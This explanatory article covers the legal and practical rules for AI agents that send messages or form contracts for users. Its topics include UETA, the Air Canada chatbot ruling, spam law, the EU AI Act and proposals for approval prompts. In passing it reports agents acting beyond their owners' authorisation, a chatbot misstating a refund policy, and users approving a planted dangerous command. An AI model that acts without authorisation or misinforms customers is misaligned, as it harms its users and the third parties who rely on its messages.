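The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted in some form. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent is any program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person's review.

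Suppose a café owner's agent asks a supplier for 40 chairs. The supplier's sales agent offers them at $90 each, and the café's agent replies "agreed". Both agents are on auto-send, and both owners are asleep. The exchange can still form a $3,600 contract. Section 14 also covers deals between an agent and a person, so the result would be the same if the supplier had typed the offer personally.

The section removes only the objection that no human took part. The supplier must still show that the café's reply counts as the owner's act, and the law applies only if both sides agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct. The owner's defence would be weak if they had set the agent up to buy furniture, but stronger if they had asked it only to compare prices. The drafters in 1999 were thinking of ordering systems that follow fixed rules, and courts have had little chance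 to decide how far the section applies when a language model agrees to something its owner never considered.

An owner who is bound by a contract may still be able to get out of it because of a mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) sets out the usual American test. The mistake must concern a basic assumption of the contract and have a material effect that hurts the person who made it, and that person must not bear the risk of the mistake. In addition, either the other side must have had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

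If the café's agent had offered $9,000 for each chair, the supplier should have noticed the mistake. An offer of $99 would look like ordinary business, so the owner would probably have to pay. Under the same contract law, people bear the risk of a mistake if they knew their knowledge was limited and went ahead anyway. A supplier could argue that this describes an owner who turned on auto-send and chose not to read the agent's messages.

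A few legal rules do favour a confirmation step. Under section 10 of the same Act, a person who makes an error while dealing with a company's automated system can sometimes undo the transaction if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error, which gives shops a good reason to show a "review your order" page. But the rule was written for a shopper who types 10 instead of 1, and it doesn't clearly help someone whose own agent made the error.

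*Building Responsible AI Agents*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, advises developers to show users when a contract is about to form and to log their consent. If the agent can't bind its user to a website's terms, the website may try to remove the agent or hold the developer liable for unauthorised access. Under this advice, an agent would need approval to book a hotel but not to send a tactless reply to a colleague.

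### The Air Canada ruling

The best-known case of a company being held responsible for what its software said is a small dispute over an Air Canada fare. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

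Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The correct policy appeared elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal found that a customer had no reason to trust one page over another.

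The user of a personal agent is in the position Air Canada was in. If a landlord's agent emails a tenant to say that a nonrefundable deposit is refundable, the tenant will blame the landlord, and the company that built the agent is a third party. The tribunal didn't have to decide what a chatbot's maker owes the business that uses it, the question that would matter most to vendors.

The ruling also rested on the duty of care that a business owes its customers. Someone whose agent gives a friend the wrong time for dinner owes the friend an apology but no compensation. The tribunal handles small claims, so its decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada.

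California law has since barred a defense much like Air Canada's. Vogel notes that companies there can no longer avoid civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The statute applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, but it doesn't make them liable by itself, since the injured person must still prove the rest of the case.

### What bulk mail costs the sender

For sales outreach, the rules are stricter and easier to enforce. The main US statute, the CAN-SPAM Act, requires commercial email to have accurate sender information, an accurate subject line, a postal address and a working way to opt out. The sender must honour opt-out requests within ten business days. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per email. Software can meet most of these requirements without human review, which the Act doesn't require.

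The European Union generally requires consent before a company sends marketing email to individuals, with an exception for existing customers. A company whose agent emails 200 strangers there may break the law even if a salesperson approves every email.

Mail providers impose a more immediate penalty. Google treats anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts as a bulk sender. It tells senders to keep the share of delivered mail that recipients report as spam below 0.1%, and never to let it reach 0.3%. For 5,000 delivered messages, those thresholds are 5 and 15 spam reports. If a sender's rate reaches 0.3%, Google may put its mail in spam folders or reject it, and won't help with delivery until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row.

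So 15 irritated strangers can block mail to thousands of other people, including customers waiting for an invoice from the same domain. Bad mail therefore does some harm to the sender as well as to recipients. But the sender still has little reason to confirm each message, because reading 5,000 emails at 20 seconds each takes nearly 28 hours. A sensible sales team would check a sample, remove people unlikely to be interested, and send less.

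Google's limit on spam complaints does little to prevent a single damaging message. One complaint in 5,000 emails is a rate of 0.02%, and Google counts it the same whether the email was an advertisement or someone's medical history. A client who receives a rival's price list is also more likely to phone the sender, or quietly use the list, than to click "report spam". Most people with a personal agent never send enough mail to count as bulk senders.

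### Disclosure rules and the few approval rules

Neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a general rule in force that requires a person to approve each message an agent sends. Most of the rules that come close require disclosure. *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required systems that ring businesses, as Instinct does, to say that they are not human. This requirement comes from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers AI systems that interact directly with people, unless it is obvious that they are AI. California has a narrower law against using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

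Disclosure protects the person who receives a message from being deceived about whether an AI sent it. But when an AI assistant identifies itself on a call to a restaurant, the user may still not know that the call is happening, and a wrong date can still cause problems for both the user and the restaurant.

Under Article 50, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Schilke and Reimann found that people trust someone less after that person discloses AI use, so publishers have an incentive to review the text and avoid the label. This exemption applies to public posts and has no equivalent for private email.

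The AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. People must be able to understand, override and stop these systems, but they don't have to approve every output. An ordinary email assistant isn't normally high-risk. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company that lets an agent reject applicants could break that law, but the violation would lie in automating the decision rather than in sending the rejection email unread.

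American brokerage firms are an exception. Under Rule 2210 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, a qualified supervisor must generally approve material before the firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Messages to fewer people fall under looser supervision. The rule shows that prior approval is workable where a firm already employs people to do it, but one approval covers a text sent to many readers, so it takes little review time per recipient. A personal agent writes a different text to each person, so each message would need its own approval.

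### Whether the law should require permission

Miriam Vogel, who runs the AI governance organisation EqualAI, argued in October 2026 that an assistant should get only the access a task requires, and that permission to read an inbox "should not automatically become permission to send emails in your name". Vogel also wants companies to decide in advance who will investigate an agent's unauthorised actions and how users will be compensated. Independent testers, in her proposal, would continuously check that agents ask before acting.

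The argument is strongest for harms that money can't repair. Vogel points out that a shop may refund a mistaken purchase, but nobody can take back an intimate disclosure. Failures are also slow to come to light, with a median of 70 days across the 59 agent incidents that the security firm Manifold has publicly recorded since July 2025. Security controls detected only 11 of them. Most of these incidents didn't involve bad emails, but they are a reason to want logs and reporting as well as approval prompts. In a crisis simulation EqualAI ran for executives, the audit trails lacked enough detail to reconstruct what the agent had done.

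One objection to requiring prompts by law is that people would click through them, as they often do with Europe's cookie banners. Most testers in Anthropic's coding study approved a planted dangerous command. A mandate could even leave users worse off, because the vendor could cite each click as consent when a user complained.

This objection is convincing against a rule that demands approval of every message, but much less so against Vogel's proposal. Separate permissions for reading and sending require only one decision, made during setup. People who want only summaries could refuse the send permission and never see a prompt. Those who grant it would still need protection against the rare disastrous message. A duty to compensate them would probably protect them better than another prompt, because the vendor's own money would be at stake.
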